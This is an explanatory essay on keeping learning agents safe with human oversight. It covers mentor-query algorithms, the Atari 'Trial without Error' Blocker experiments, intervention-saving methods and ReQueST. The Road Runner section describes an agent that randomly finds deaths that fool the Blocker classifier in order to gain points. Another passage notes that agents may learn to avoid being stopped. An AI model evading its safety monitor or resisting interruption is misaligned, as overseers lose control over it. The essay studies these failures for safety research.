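### An algorithm for a mentor with learnable habits

The positive theorem requires the mentor's policy to belong to a class that the agent knows and that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the policies in the class can produce every possible combination of answers. For example, suppose each policy pushes on if the vase is further away than a certain distance and otherwise stops, and this distance differs between policies. In any single situation, some policies push on and others stop. But none stops far from the vase and pushes on closer to it, so the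 class can't produce all four combinations of answers for two situations, and its VC dimension is 1. For the coin-toss mentors above, the VC dimension grows without limit.

When the class has finite VC dimension, the theorem also requires some randomness in the situations, so that they don't concentrate in a tiny region. If an opponent can pick every situation exactly, the class must have finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure equal to the number of errors such an opponent can force on the best possible learner.

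For two actions, the algorithm works as follows:

1. The agent replaces the class with a finite list of candidate policies that approximate it, and gives each the same weight.
2. On every step, it asks the mentor with a small fixed probability, whatever the situation. It then lowers the weight of each candidate that would have answered wrongly.
3. On the other steps, it draws a candidate at random, favouring those with high weight, and looks at the action the candidate proposes.
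4. It searches its stored answers for the nearest situation in which the mentor chose that same action. If even the nearest is too far away, it asks the mentor, follows the answer and stores it.
5. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

A situation counts as familiar only if the robot has a stored answer from a nearby case in which the mentor took the proposed action. Suppose a candidate proposes to push on past the vase. A stored answer from almost the same spot doesn't make the situation familiar if the mentor stopped there.

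The random questions keep the number of errors low, and the distance check keeps each error cheap, because the agent only reuses answers from close by. With d for the VC or Littlestone dimension, and σ for how evenly the situations are spread, the regret is at most of the order

(dL/σ) × T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T

With one feature and a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 100 errors and asks about 100,000 questions. Each error carries a risk of at most 1 in 10,000, so together they add about 1%. On longer runs the agent makes more errors, but the risk of each one shrinks faster than their number grows.

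Plaut, Zhu and Russell give a simpler algorithm with exact constants for mentors who switch between actions only a few times along a single feature. The agent divides the feature's range into intervals, asks the mentor once in each, and repeats the answer there. Once it has used an interval often enough, it splits that interval in two. Suppose again that L = 1, the feature lies between 0 and 1, and the agent takes a million steps, asking at most 100,000 questions. If the mentor stops within a fixed distance of the vase, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is within one percentage point of the mentor's. With a coin-toss mentor, the agent's chance of causing a catastrophe can be about one in four.

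Under both algorithms, the agent asks when it has no nearby example of the mentor doing the same thing. It doesn't have to suspect harm first, as it would under the rule of asking when disapproval seems likely. But it also asks about many unfamiliar situations that are harmless.

### Getting the laundry done as well

An agent could avoid catastrophe and still be useless, like a robot that never moves the basket. Unlike the 2024 model, the 2025 paper measures ordinary reward, in environments where actions have lasting effects and nobody resets the agent. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned in a separate run from the same start. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, every step the agent spends in Hell counts against it.

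Plaut and co-authors prove in a 2025 paper that an agent with the safety guarantee also does well by this measure, with no change to its algorithm. Its total lost reward is at most T + 1 times its added-up safety regret. With one feature, the safety regret shrinks roughly like T^(−1/4), so the lost reward grows like T^(3/4) and the average loss per step goes to zero.

The proof relies on the agent never observing payoffs, so its guarantee holds for every payoff function with local generalisation at once. Some of these functions measure how far the agent's chances of reaching various states have drifted from the mentor's. An agent that does well on all of them has to end up in much the same places as the mentor, including at the washing machine. This also requires that the probabilities of moving from one state to the next generalise locally. The result doesn't imply that avoiding catastrophe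 in one particular house is enough for high reward there.

The guarantee is that the agent will do about as well as the mentor. Kosoy's earlier theorem allows the agent to do better, but only with finitely many states and hypotheses about the world. It assumes that the advisor never walks into a trap and sometimes takes the best action. The agent acts alone only if the advisor would sometimes take the same action under every hypothesis the agent still considers. Otherwise, it lets the advisor choose. Because the advisor avoids traps, any action it sometimes takes must be safe, and the agent can then work out which of the safe actions is best.

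### A mentor who knows, and who is there

A guarantee relative to the mentor is only as good as the mentor. If the owner handles the basket safely with probability 0.999 per step, an agent that copies the owner perfectly has zero regret but still has a 63% chance of breaking the vase within 1,000 steps. Plaut, Zhu and Russell argue that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications where no such mentor exists.

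The mentor also has to answer every question before the agent acts, so the model doesn't cover cases where the mentor can't answer, such as when an owner is asleep. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that has no mentor but can always abstain for a reward of zero. If it acts, the reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. They prove that an agent that always acts on its first step, however unfamiliar the situation, can have infinite expected regret. They also prove that if all situations are far from familiar ones, no algorithm can bring the average regret to zero, because the agent can't explore safely.

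Their own algorithm acts only within a limited distance of a situation where acting is known to be beneficial, and it stops acting in any part of that region where the results have been bad. Without a mentor, then, the agent must again learn from harm it has done. The distance limit keeps that harm from being catastrophic, provided that similar situations have similar results.

### Recognising an unfamiliar situation

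These guarantees all depend on a sound measure of similarity. In the 2025 paper's example, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, a description that treats size as a plain number makes two very different cases look similar. The agent doesn't need to know L or the full description of situations, but it needs exact distances to its stored cases. Plaut and his co-authors compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

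Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested how well practical detectors work in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the far right during training but could be anywhere in the test, where agents trained this way tend to run past it to the right-hand wall. The researchers let the agent ask a second agent, trained on the test levels, for its next move, and ran each method on 1,000 levels.

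Every method of asking for help did better than no help. But agents that asked when they were unsure which action to take mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after they had missed the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better, and detectors that looked for unusual images or unusual activity inside the agent's network did about as well as random asking. If the mistake were a one-off harm, asking at the wall would be too late to prevent it, just as disapproval would be.

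To find out what went wrong, Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers on the test levels themselves to decide when to ask. Both did far better than the other methods. The one given the game's images asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The one given only the agent's internal representation asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it wasn't (13.4%), and mostly asked near ledges. They conclude that the agent's network probably didn't represent the coin at all, since running to the right had been enough during training.

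None of these methods is the algorithm from the theorems, so the results don't refute the theorems, but they do suggest that local generalisation is hard to obtain in practice. If the robot's description of the hall leaves out vases, a hall with a vase and one without are at distance zero, and the robot will reuse the answer "push on" with full confidence.

### The price of many features

Adding features to the description makes it more likely that the vase is in it, but the number of questions rises steeply. To have a stored answer close to every situation, the agent needs a few points along a line, many more across a square, and vastly more in ten dimensions. For a million steps, with all constants set to 1 and logarithms left out, the limits in the 2024 theorem come to:

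| Features (n) | Share of steps with a question | Added risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 25% | 6% |
| 10 | 72% | 52% |
| 100 | 97% | 93% |

These are worst-case limits rather than forecasts. Only their trend means much, and it is discouraging. With ten features, the share of steps on which the agent asks a question falls to 10% only after 10⁴² steps. The 2025 paper's version needs somewhat fewer questions (about 53% of steps with ten features), but the paper describes the algorithm as not ready for practical use. It suggests starting the agent with recorded examples, so that the mentor doesn't have to cover the whole space by answering questions.

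*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses no measure of distance. Its agent is wary of novelty, like the earlier pessimistic agent of Cohen and Hutter. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its designers make it treat a huge loss as possible too. After a long run of good rewards, it expects that trying something new could add little and might bring that loss. When the value it expects falls below a fixed threshold, a mentor takes over. Mentors also take over at random for short stretches, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from them.

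They prove that the agent's performance catches up with that of its best mentor on almost all steps, and that the agent, when acting on its own, is never the first to cause an event that a short enough program can recognise. The imagined loss has to double for every extra bit in that program. So the number of features no longer matters, but how simply the harm can be described does. A short program may be able to recognise "the basket enters the square with the vase", but probably not "the owner will mind".

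The agent is also impossible to compute exactly, since it considers every computable environment. It treats good and bad novelty alike, so it won't achieve something new unless a mentor does so first. Ebtekar and Cohen mention another difficulty, which affects people as much as programs, that a mentor has to start from whatever situation the agent has created. For example, an owner who would never let the basket get within a hand's breadth of the vase may not know what to do if the robot asks for help when the basket is already that close.

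### Showing and objecting

A mentor's answer comes before the action and tells the agent more than disapproval does. Suppose a situation allows ten actions and only one of them is safe. A mentor identifies the safe action in one answer, while each "no" rules out a single action. An agent that tries the actions in random order and hears "no" after each harm causes 4.5 harms on average before it finds the safe one. If it proposes each action first and waits for a verdict, it hears the same number of refusals but does no damage.

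In return, the mentor has to know what to do. Ebtekar and Cohen count it as an advantage that their mentors need to know only one safe action and don't have to recognise every catastrophic one. But many owners can recognise a bad action more easily than they can supply a safe one. They couldn't steer a robot arm through a crowded hall, but they can see that the basket is heading for the vase.

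## A person who blocks actions before they happen: the Atari experiments

An owner who sees the basket heading for the vase can stop the robot in time if each command reaches her before it reaches the motors. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) gave a person this power over agents learning to play Atari games. Those agents are long out of date, but in late 2026 roboticists were still working on the scheme's main problem, which is how much of the person's time it takes.

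Each step goes as follows:

1. The agent observes the state and proposes an action.
2. The person lets the action through or, if it is catastrophic, sends a safe action to the game instead.
3. After a block, the agent receives a penalty in place of the reward.
4. A program stores the state, the proposed action and the person's decision.

Saunders and colleagues call an action catastrophic if the person finds it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. The person's decisions define the category, so nobody has to define it in advance. After collecting enough decisions, the researchers train a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate them. Once the Blocker does well on stored cases it wasn't trained on, it permanently replaces the person.

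Nothing has to go wrong in the world before the person can object. The agent only has to propose the harmful action while someone is watching. Under decoupled approval, the agent might execute an action that nobody had judged, whereas here the verdict decides what the agent does. (Permission prompts in language-model agents put the user in the same position.)

### A lava pit and a speed limit

Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) had described the idea half a year earlier, in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, and two of them went on to work on the Atari experiments. In their example, an agent crosses a grid where it gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 200 for falling into a lava pit. A program relays all messages between the agent and the grid. If the agent tries to step into the lava, the program keeps it where it is and gives it a penalty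 at least as large as the lava's. The agent gets no sign that anyone intervened. It observes only that the step brought a penalty and left it on the same square, so it learns to avoid lava without ever falling in.

On a grid this small, the program can keep a table of blocked actions. The person may have to stay until the agent has attempted each catastrophic action once, and can then leave. In a larger world, where situations rarely repeat exactly, a classifier has to replace the table.

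The person's judgement needn't be exact. Suppose her estimates of actions' long-run value are never off by more than β, and she blocks every action that looks more than 2β worse than the best one. Abel and colleagues prove that she then never blocks the best action, and that every action she allows is at most 4β worse than the best. For example, if her estimates are never off by more than 5 units, every action she allows is at most 20 units worse than the best, so she would block an action that is 100 units worse because it breaks a vase.

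The experiment used a program in place of the person. In Catcher, a simplified version of the table-tennis game Pong, the program blocked any action that would push the agent's paddle over a speed limit. A second agent could break the limit but received a large penalty each time. After 400,000 actions the second agent was doing almost as well as the first, but its total reward over the whole period was about five times worse because of the penalties it received while learning the limit.

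### Three games with a person in charge

Saunders and colleagues put real people in the loop, namely two of themselves. Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so they declared one in each of three games:

| Game | Declared catastrophe | What replaced a blocked action | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | The paddle moved up | No catastrophes |
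| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | The same move without firing | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The character dies on Level 1, usually by touching the Coyote that chases it | The agent had to choose again | 0.0001 deaths per frame |

A person watched every frame for about 4.5 hours, with the game slowed down so they could keep up. The researchers then paused the game and trained the Blocker on the screen images. After that, the game ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours, with the Blocker in the person's place.

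The Blocker scores each proposed action by how likely the person would be to block it, and blocks every action that scores above a threshold. The threshold can start very low, even though the Blocker will then also stop many harmless actions, because a missed catastrophe is much worse than a needless block. The researchers can then raise the threshold until the agent can learn the game.

Without oversight, an agent caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When the person and then the Blocker oversaw them, the agents in Pong and Space Invaders caused none and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell fiftyfold, from one death every 200 frames to one every 10,000. At the lower rate, an agent still dies 1,000 times in ten million frames.

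The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not trained with. Saunders and colleagues tested it on several, including one that had earlier been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone, and it stopped every attempt to enter. This suggests that a Blocker may be reusable when the agent is replaced. However, the researchers had chosen a simple catastrophe, which can be recognised from little more than the height of one paddle.

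### A penalty without a block

To separate the effect of blocking from the effect of the penalty, Saunders and colleagues trained comparison agents that were penalised for catastrophic actions but free to take them. In Pong and Road Runner they made the penalty larger than the highest total reward an agent could collect in a whole game. The size matters because, as Leike and colleagues point out, an agent may accept a large negative reward if larger rewards follow later. An agent cannot take a blocked action, however large the later rewards. Space Invaders is a weak test of penalties because the learning algorithm cut every reward to +1 or −1, so the penalty could never be large enough. The comparison agent in that game caused on the order of 100,000 catastrophes.

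Like any feedback on executed actions, penalties alone can't prevent the first catastrophe, and in Pong they didn't stop later ones either. A person blocked the penalised agent during the first phase of training, so it had received the penalty many times before it was able to enter the forbidden zone. It still entered the zone at a low but steady rate afterwards, fewer than a hundred times in about 16 million frames, with no sign that the rate was falling towards zero.

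To find out why, the researchers took an agent that had the Blocker and counted how often it tried to enter the zone. They varied two things. The agent either chose at random among actions, favouring those it rated highly, or always took its top-rated action. And its network either kept adjusting to new experience or stayed frozen. The table gives attempted catastrophes per game:

| How the agent chose | Still learning | Frozen |
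|---|---|---|
| At random, favouring highly rated actions | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the top-rated action | 0.079 | 0 |

Always taking the top-rated action made things worse, so random choice was not the main cause. Presumably, this was because such an agent repeats a bad action for as long as its network rates it highest. Freezing the network helped in both cases. Saunders and colleagues conclude that the agent was forgetting. Once it avoids the zone, it no longer experiences the penalty, but its other learning keeps changing the same network. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and 0.3. At 0.3, it soon tries the action, is penalized, and learns again to avoid it.

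Randomness still caused some attempts, since the frozen agent that chose at random made about one every 330 games. The only agent that made no attempts could no longer learn.

So a penalised agent can do the same damage twice, once before it learns and again when it forgets. Blocking prevents the first instance, since a robot that receives a penalty for a blocked attempt can learn about the vase while the vase is still whole. But the robot could still break the vase later. If the person goes home after a month of blocking and the robot relapses on 1.2% of days, the rate per game in Pong, the vase has about a 30% chance of lasting another hundred days. With a washable rug, forgetting only means an occasional cleaning bill. The vase still needs blocking after the robot has learned, which is why the Blocker stays in place permanently.

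*Look Before You Leap (2021)*, a direct successor, addressed forgetting by storing safe and unsafe experiences separately. It also trained several Blockers instead of one, so that disagreement among them could show where their predictions were uncertain.

### When the agent gains from the Blocker's mistakes

The first Blocker for Road Runner failed. Deaths were rare for a long time, but after 16 million frames the agent died almost as often as one without oversight.

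The agent can gain points in this game if its character dies at the right moment, because it then repeats part of Level 1, where it scores more than it can on the harder Level 2. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this. By trying things at random, the agent eventually found another way of dying that looked unlike anything in the Blocker's training images. The Blocker did not stop it, so the agent got the extra points and learned to keep doing it.

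Saunders and colleagues describe this as a random search for inputs that fool the Blocker. The rewards favor such inputs, because the agent is penalized for every attempt that the Blocker catches but not for those it misses. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI (2026)* describes a related risk, that an agent rewarded for finishing a task may learn to avoid being stopped. A household robot that saves three seconds by passing close to the vase has a small incentive to avoid being stopped too. The Blocker's accuracy on stored examples is therefore a poor guide to its later performance, since the agent changes and starts to propose actions that nobody has labelled.

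To repair the Blocker, the researchers spent only 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames it had trained on, then trained it again. The average death rate fell by a factor of 20, from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. The first Blocker had cut deaths by a factor of only 2.5 compared with no oversight. A tired person who presses the button a moment late or misses a frame apparently does a lot of damage to the classifier that learns from them. But the corrected Blocker still failed to prevent some deaths, so bad labels can't have been the whole problem.

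### From four hours to 110 days

The person has to stay until the Blocker has enough examples. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time as

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the average time the person takes per observation, ρ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and N is the number of attempted catastrophes needed to train the Blocker. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

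Both N and ρ were small here. The catastrophe was so simple that the Blocker needed few examples, and they came quickly because a beginner at Pong often heads for the bottom of the screen. After about 200,000 frames the agent had learned to avoid the zone, and ρ rose to around 100,000. Had the researchers started with an agent that was already this careful, the same 120 examples would have taken far longer:

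| Observations per attempted catastrophe | Watching time for 120 examples |
|---|---|
| 166 | 4.4 hours |
| 1,000 | 27 hours |
| 10,000 | 11 days |
| 100,000 | 111 days |

Those are 24-hour days, so a person working eight hours a day would need 333 working days to teach the Blocker where the bottom of the screen is.

So the less often an agent attempts a harmful action, the more uneventful frames the person has to watch for each useful one. Such an agent still needs a Blocker. A robot that makes a decision every 33 milliseconds makes 100,000 of them in 55 minutes, so one that tries to damage the vase only once in 100,000 decisions would still try about once an hour, which is far too often.

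The Space Invaders experiment showed that the penalty makes the problem worse. The agent starts on the left of the screen. When the person blocked it from shooting the left-hand barrier, it learned to stay to the left of that barrier, where it never got a penalty. It didn't go near the middle and right-hand barriers for many games, so the Blocker got no examples of shooting at them. The researchers estimated that the person would have had to keep labelling for 70 hours. They solved this by starting some games with the agent in the centre or on the right, which is easy in a simulator and sometimes possible in a house.

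Some catastrophes become possible only far into a task. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of many rooms with ledges to fall from, the agents of 2017 might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room that has a ledge. Saunders and colleagues estimated that a person would have to oversee the agent for a year or more. At 0.8 seconds per frame, 100 million frames would take about two and a half years of continuous oversight.

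One remedy they suggest is an agent that explores aggressively and attempts many catastrophes early, while the person is there to block them. This lowers ρ, but it relies on the person blocking every attempt. If she misses one in a thousand, 120 attempts at the only vase leave about an 11% chance that it breaks during training. Abel and colleagues had suggested enlarging the dataset instead, by adding noise to recorded situations while keeping their labels. An agent with a learned simulator might also discover catastrophes without attempting them.

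In an ordinary household, a robot may never produce enough examples of a mistake for its owner to stop watching it. A robot that makes 200 trips past the vase and heads for it on 1% of them produces two examples. Even the simple catastrophe in Pong needed 120.

### Harms that nobody can stop at the last moment

All three catastrophes in the Atari experiments were what Saunders and colleagues call locally avoidable, meaning that the agent can prevent them by changing course just before they happen. For example, the paddle can move up when it is about to enter the zone. The person has to see what is about to happen and know one action that prevents it, but doesn't have to be good at the game.

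Losing a point in Pong is different because, when the ball is about to pass the paddle, often no move can reach it and the agent made its mistake hundreds of frames earlier. A person who blocks one action at a time can prevent the harm only while at least one available action still avoids it. The person would therefore have to block an earlier action that looks harmless, which takes real skill at the game, and the Blocker would have to learn to recognise that earlier moment too.

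Abel and colleagues compare a slow car, which can brake in front of an obstacle, with a fast one whose momentum carries it on. Speed matters in the same way for a robot moving a laundry basket. Suppose the robot can slow down by 1 metre per second every second, and its owner takes 0.8 seconds to react, as the overseer in Pong did. After she notices the danger, the basket travels another 18 centimetres if it was moving at 0.2 metres per second, and 1.3 metres if it was moving at 1 metre per second. In a narrow hall, breaking the vase is therefore a locally avoidable harm only if the robot is moving slowly.

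In the experiments, the game was slow enough for the person to judge each action. A robot that makes a decision every 33 milliseconds would have to slow down 24-fold to give its owner 0.8 seconds to judge each one, so a ten-minute trip with the laundry would take four hours. The robot also can't pause some events, such as the fall of a vase that is already tipping.

Leike and colleagues add that blocking puts an extra burden on the person, who has to understand which actions can lead to unacceptable outcomes. The owner could easily stop the robot from walking away from an open front door, but only if she realizes the cat might escape.

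### Sparing the person's time

Work from 2025 and 2026 tries to reduce the person's labour, either by having the agent call the person only when it needs help or by having a program make most of the interventions.

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, let an expert watch the agent's first one or two runs. The agent learned from these to predict when the expert would step in, and afterwards it called for help when that seemed likely. In a driving simulator, the agent practised for about 7,700 steps, and the expert had to attend to 1,900 of them. The trained agent then completed 82% of test drives. With a similar amount of the expert's attention (2,000 steps), a method in which the expert watched everything reached 61%. The expert was itself a trained network, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method predicts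 when a real person would step in.

This saves time because nobody watches the other 5,800 steps. Saunders and colleagues had already said that, for every new kind of catastrophe, the program in such a scheme must either block the action itself or make sure the person is looking. An agent that learns from one or two runs when to call the person has no examples of harms that didn't come up in those runs.

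*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes a method that produces several labels from each intervention. The method predicts the states that would have followed if the agent had carried on, and assumes that the person would have made the same correction in all of them. Some of the labels are therefore for dangerous states that the agent never entered. Predicting further ahead covers more of these states, but more of the labels may be wrong.

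A program can also intervene by itself, as the Blocker did. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, trained a model to predict failures a few steps ahead and a second policy to take over when the predicted risk is too high. On a real robot arm, this cut the failures that needed a person's help, such as damage to a fragile object, by 73.1%. People demonstrate failures beforehand, which avoids the long wait for the agent to attempt rare ones. This works with objects people are willing to damage, or with stand-ins. About a quarter of the failures remained, so an irreplaceable vase would still be at risk.

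The largest reductions in human effort involve a different kind of intervention. In a robot-training method called HIL-SERL, an operator takes over whenever the robot arm needs correcting. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *UniIntervene* that most of this effort goes into attempts that are not dangerous but are making no progress. Their program detects such attempts and steers the arm back to a promising position, which reduced the share of steps under human control from 34.3% to 14.6%. In *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), the program learns when to intervene while the robot is learning, and the share was 0.77% on five tasks, compared with 54.03% for HIL-SERL.

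That figure counts only the steps on which a person controlled the arm, not the time spent watching it. In the longest task, 131 minutes of training to move a ring, it corresponds to about 24 seconds of human control. But Lin and colleagues kept human takeover as the safety override, which required someone to watch the robot. They report that people used it mainly early on, when the robot could enter unsafe states. With the vase, most of the owner's effort would also go into watching, since the owner may need to press the button only once.

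In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu et al. (2026) call the need for constant human vigilance a "scalability paradox", because people make training safe but their fatigue, slowness and cost limit how much training is possible. Their system instead uses a single demonstration to guide the robot and recover from failures without human help. When Lin and colleagues tested the system on their own five tasks, however, people still had to control 14.29% of the steps, because the demonstration didn't cover every way of failing.

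*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* points out that people may take over less often without doing less work overall, because they may spend more time on labels, audits and approvals. It recommends focusing human attention where automation has no safe action or no trustworthy evidence, for instance just before an irreversible contact.

It is uncertain whether people would step in at that moment. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks. People tended to take over when the robot's progress had stalled or reversed over the preceding steps, though its actions just before then were about as good as at other times. Many simulated supervisors instead intervene when the robot's next action is bad. The people's corrections were also often poor. They were helping a robot to learn, with nothing breakable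 at stake, so they may be quicker to stop a robot that is about to destroy something. But a robot pushing its basket towards the washing machine makes good progress until it hits the vase in its way, so a supervisor who reacts to stalled progress might not stop it in time.

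## Judging imagined trajectories: the ReQueST experiments

A supervisor has no such deadline if the collision happens only in a simulation. The robot predicts what would happen if it pushed the basket straight through the hall and shows its owner the predicted crash, so she can object while the real vase is still on its stand. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces a method based on this idea, ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization").

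A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and an imagined trajectory is one that the agent has simulated but not carried out. The simulator is a dynamics model, a program that learns from examples to predict which state follows an action. Someone who judges a single action, as in the box-pushing experiments, has to imagine its consequences, whereas an imagined trajectory shows those consequences if the simulator predicts them correctly.

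### From a simulator to an agent

At the start, the agent doesn't know how its environment works, what the person wants or which states are unsafe. The person knows what she wants and can recognise an unsafe state, but her time is expensive. ReQueST goes through five steps:

1. The agent collects trajectories in the real environment, without any feedback, and trains the dynamics model on them.
2. It uses the dynamics model to make up new trajectories, looking for those whose labels would teach it most.
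3. The person labels each step of these trajectories as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. The agent fits a reward model to the labels. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the person is satisfied with what the reward model has learned.
5. The agent starts work. It searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward, carries out the first action, and plans again.

The reward model consists of four neural networks that learn from the same labels. It averages their estimates of how likely a step is to be good, neutral or unsafe, and turns them into a predicted reward:

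R̂ = P(good) × R_good + P(neutral) × R_neutral + P(unsafe) × R_unsafe

The person supplies the labels, but the designers choose the three values of R. In one test, a good step was worth 1, a neutral step 0 and an unsafe step −10, so a step that is either good or unsafe looks worth taking if the chance that it is unsafe is below 1 in 11, or about 9%. In a racing game, where the designers didn't want the car to drive too cautiously, they set the values to 10, 0 and −1, which raises the limit to 91%. Both limits would be too high if an unsafe step could break the only vase in the house.

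### Choosing which futures to show

Most imagined trajectories would be a waste of the person's time. Reddy and colleagues use four criteria to pick them, and generate one trajectory for each criterion in every round. In the racing game, where leaving the road counted as unsafe, the results looked like this:

| The agent looks for | Purpose | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| The greatest uncertainty, where the four networks disagree most | To get labels that will change the predictions | Drove to the edge of the road and slowed down |
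| The highest predicted reward | To find behaviour that the reward model wrongly rates as good | Drove along the road and took a bend |
| The lowest predicted reward | To collect examples of unsafe behaviour | Left the road as quickly as possible |
| The greatest novelty | To cover behaviour unlike anything labelled so far | Stood still |

Seeking the lowest predicted reward would be reckless in a real house, because the robot would try to do whatever it predicted was worst. A person would have had to block every attempt by an Atari agent that sought out catastrophes, but no blocking is needed in a simulator. Of the four criteria, seeking low predicted reward mattered most in the racing game, because the agent rarely reaches unsafe states unless it looks for them.

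Each search also has to decide how realistic the trajectory should be. The agent picks the trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

J(τ) measures how well the trajectory meets the criterion, and p(τ) is the probability the dynamics model assigns to it. For an improbable trajectory, log p(τ) is a large negative number, so a high λ keeps the trajectories close to what could really happen. With λ at zero, the agent may show the basket jumping from the bedroom to the vase in a single step. Such a clip may be informative, but the person may not understand it, and the robot may never be in that situation.

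The best value of λ depended on the task. In the racing game, trajectories that strictly followed the dynamics model worked best. In a test with images of handwritten digits, an intermediate value worked best. The navigation test needed λ = 0, but Reddy and colleagues designed that test so that realistic trajectories would fail.

### A trap the agent had never entered

In the navigation test, an agent moved around a square with a goal region and a trap. During training it started in the lower left corner, from which it could reach the goal without going near the trap in the upper right. For the final test it started in the upper right corner, so it had to go around the trap to reach the goal. A program that knew the correct labels provided them in place of a person.

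Agents that got feedback only on real trajectories rarely encountered the trap in training. Their reward models misclassified every unsafe state, and in the final test the agents ended up in the trap 75% of the time and never reached the goal. ReQueST's reward model classified all the unsafe states correctly, although the agent had not visited any of them while learning the rewards, and the agent then avoided the trap entirely. But it reached the goal in only roughly 60 to 80% of runs, according to a chart in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019).

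The imagined trajectories also helped correct an error about the goal. The first labelled examples came from a demonstration that moved up and to the right until it reached the goal. The reward model trained on them predicted even higher reward further up and to the right. When the agent looked for the highest predicted reward, it therefore proposed the upper right corner, which the simulated person labelled neutral. An agent that learned from its own real behaviour would have had to go to the corner before getting that label.

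Two details make this result less impressive than it sounds. The researchers wrote the dynamics model by hand instead of having the agent learn it. And each imagined trajectory had only one step, from the starting corner to any point in the square, although a real step could cover at most a hundredth of the square's side. In effect, the agent chose positions in the square and asked whether they were safe, which is close to the random queries of the box-pushing experiments. ReQueST did learn faster than a comparison method that asked about random positions, but much of its advantage over learning from real trajectories probably came from being able to ask about places where the agent had never been.

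That advantage also depended on the change of starting point. When the agent started the final test in the same corner as in training, ReQueST did no better than learning from real trajectories, and sometimes worse. So ReQueST helps when the robot will meet situations that its training didn't cover. A vase added to the hall after the robot has learned its way around would be one such situation, as long as the simulator can show a vase.

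### The simulator has to learn somewhere

The racing game, unlike the navigation test, used a learned dynamics model, and the agent collected the training data by acting at random. This reintroduces the original problem, because a robot that moves at random through a hall to learn how baskets behave may well knock over the vase before anyone has labelled a trajectory.

Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may visit unsafe states in this phase, but they point out that the same simulator can then be used for any number of tasks, which spreads the harm across them. This is a reasonable answer if the harm is a stained rug. If the robot stains the rug five times while exploring and the simulator is then used for 50 tasks, that is one stain for every ten tasks. But if the robot breaks the household's only vase, the vase is gone no matter how many tasks the simulator is used for.

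They also suggest training the simulator on safe demonstrations by experts or on examples of past failures. Safe demonstrations avoid the harm, but they contain no accidents for the simulator to learn from. It wasn't obvious that a simulator trained this way could produce accidents for a person to judge, or that people could understand its output.

### People explore and the agent imagines the rest

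In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested this with real people. Their agent saw a three-dimensional arena from a first-person view and had to eat three apples by walking up to them. Two were in the open, and the third was behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version the arena had no walls, and falling off the edge counted as unsafe and ended the episode.

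Twenty contractors steered the agent around the arena for eight hours each, with instructions to visit as many places as possible, from as many angles as possible, without falling off. They produced about 15,000 trajectories, from which a neural network learned to predict the next images. It trained for about two weeks on eight graphics processors.

Judging the imagined trajectories took only 10 person-hours. A contractor watched short clips from the simulator and drew a curve under each one to show how well the agent was doing at every moment. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to the bottom of the scale as soon as it came close to the edge. In the first 500 clips, the agent acted at random. For the next 200, the researchers used two of the four original criteria, and the agent looked for the highest and lowest rewards its reward model predicted.

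About 94% of the people's time therefore went into the simulator and 6% into judgements. The agent also stopped improving noticeably after only about 250 curves, so further judgements added little. A household with a good simulator of its hall could probably teach the robot about the vase in an afternoon, but most of the work would be building the simulator.

The comparison agent learned in the ordinary way, by acting in the arena and receiving 1 point for each apple and −1 for each fall. Like the penalised Atari agents, it was free to take the harmful action. The results were:

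| Agent | Apples eaten, out of 3 | Falls |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 3 | More than 900 during training, even in the best case |
| ReQueST | 2 | 3 to 20 times fewer than the ordinary learner |
| Random movement | 1 | In about half of the test episodes |

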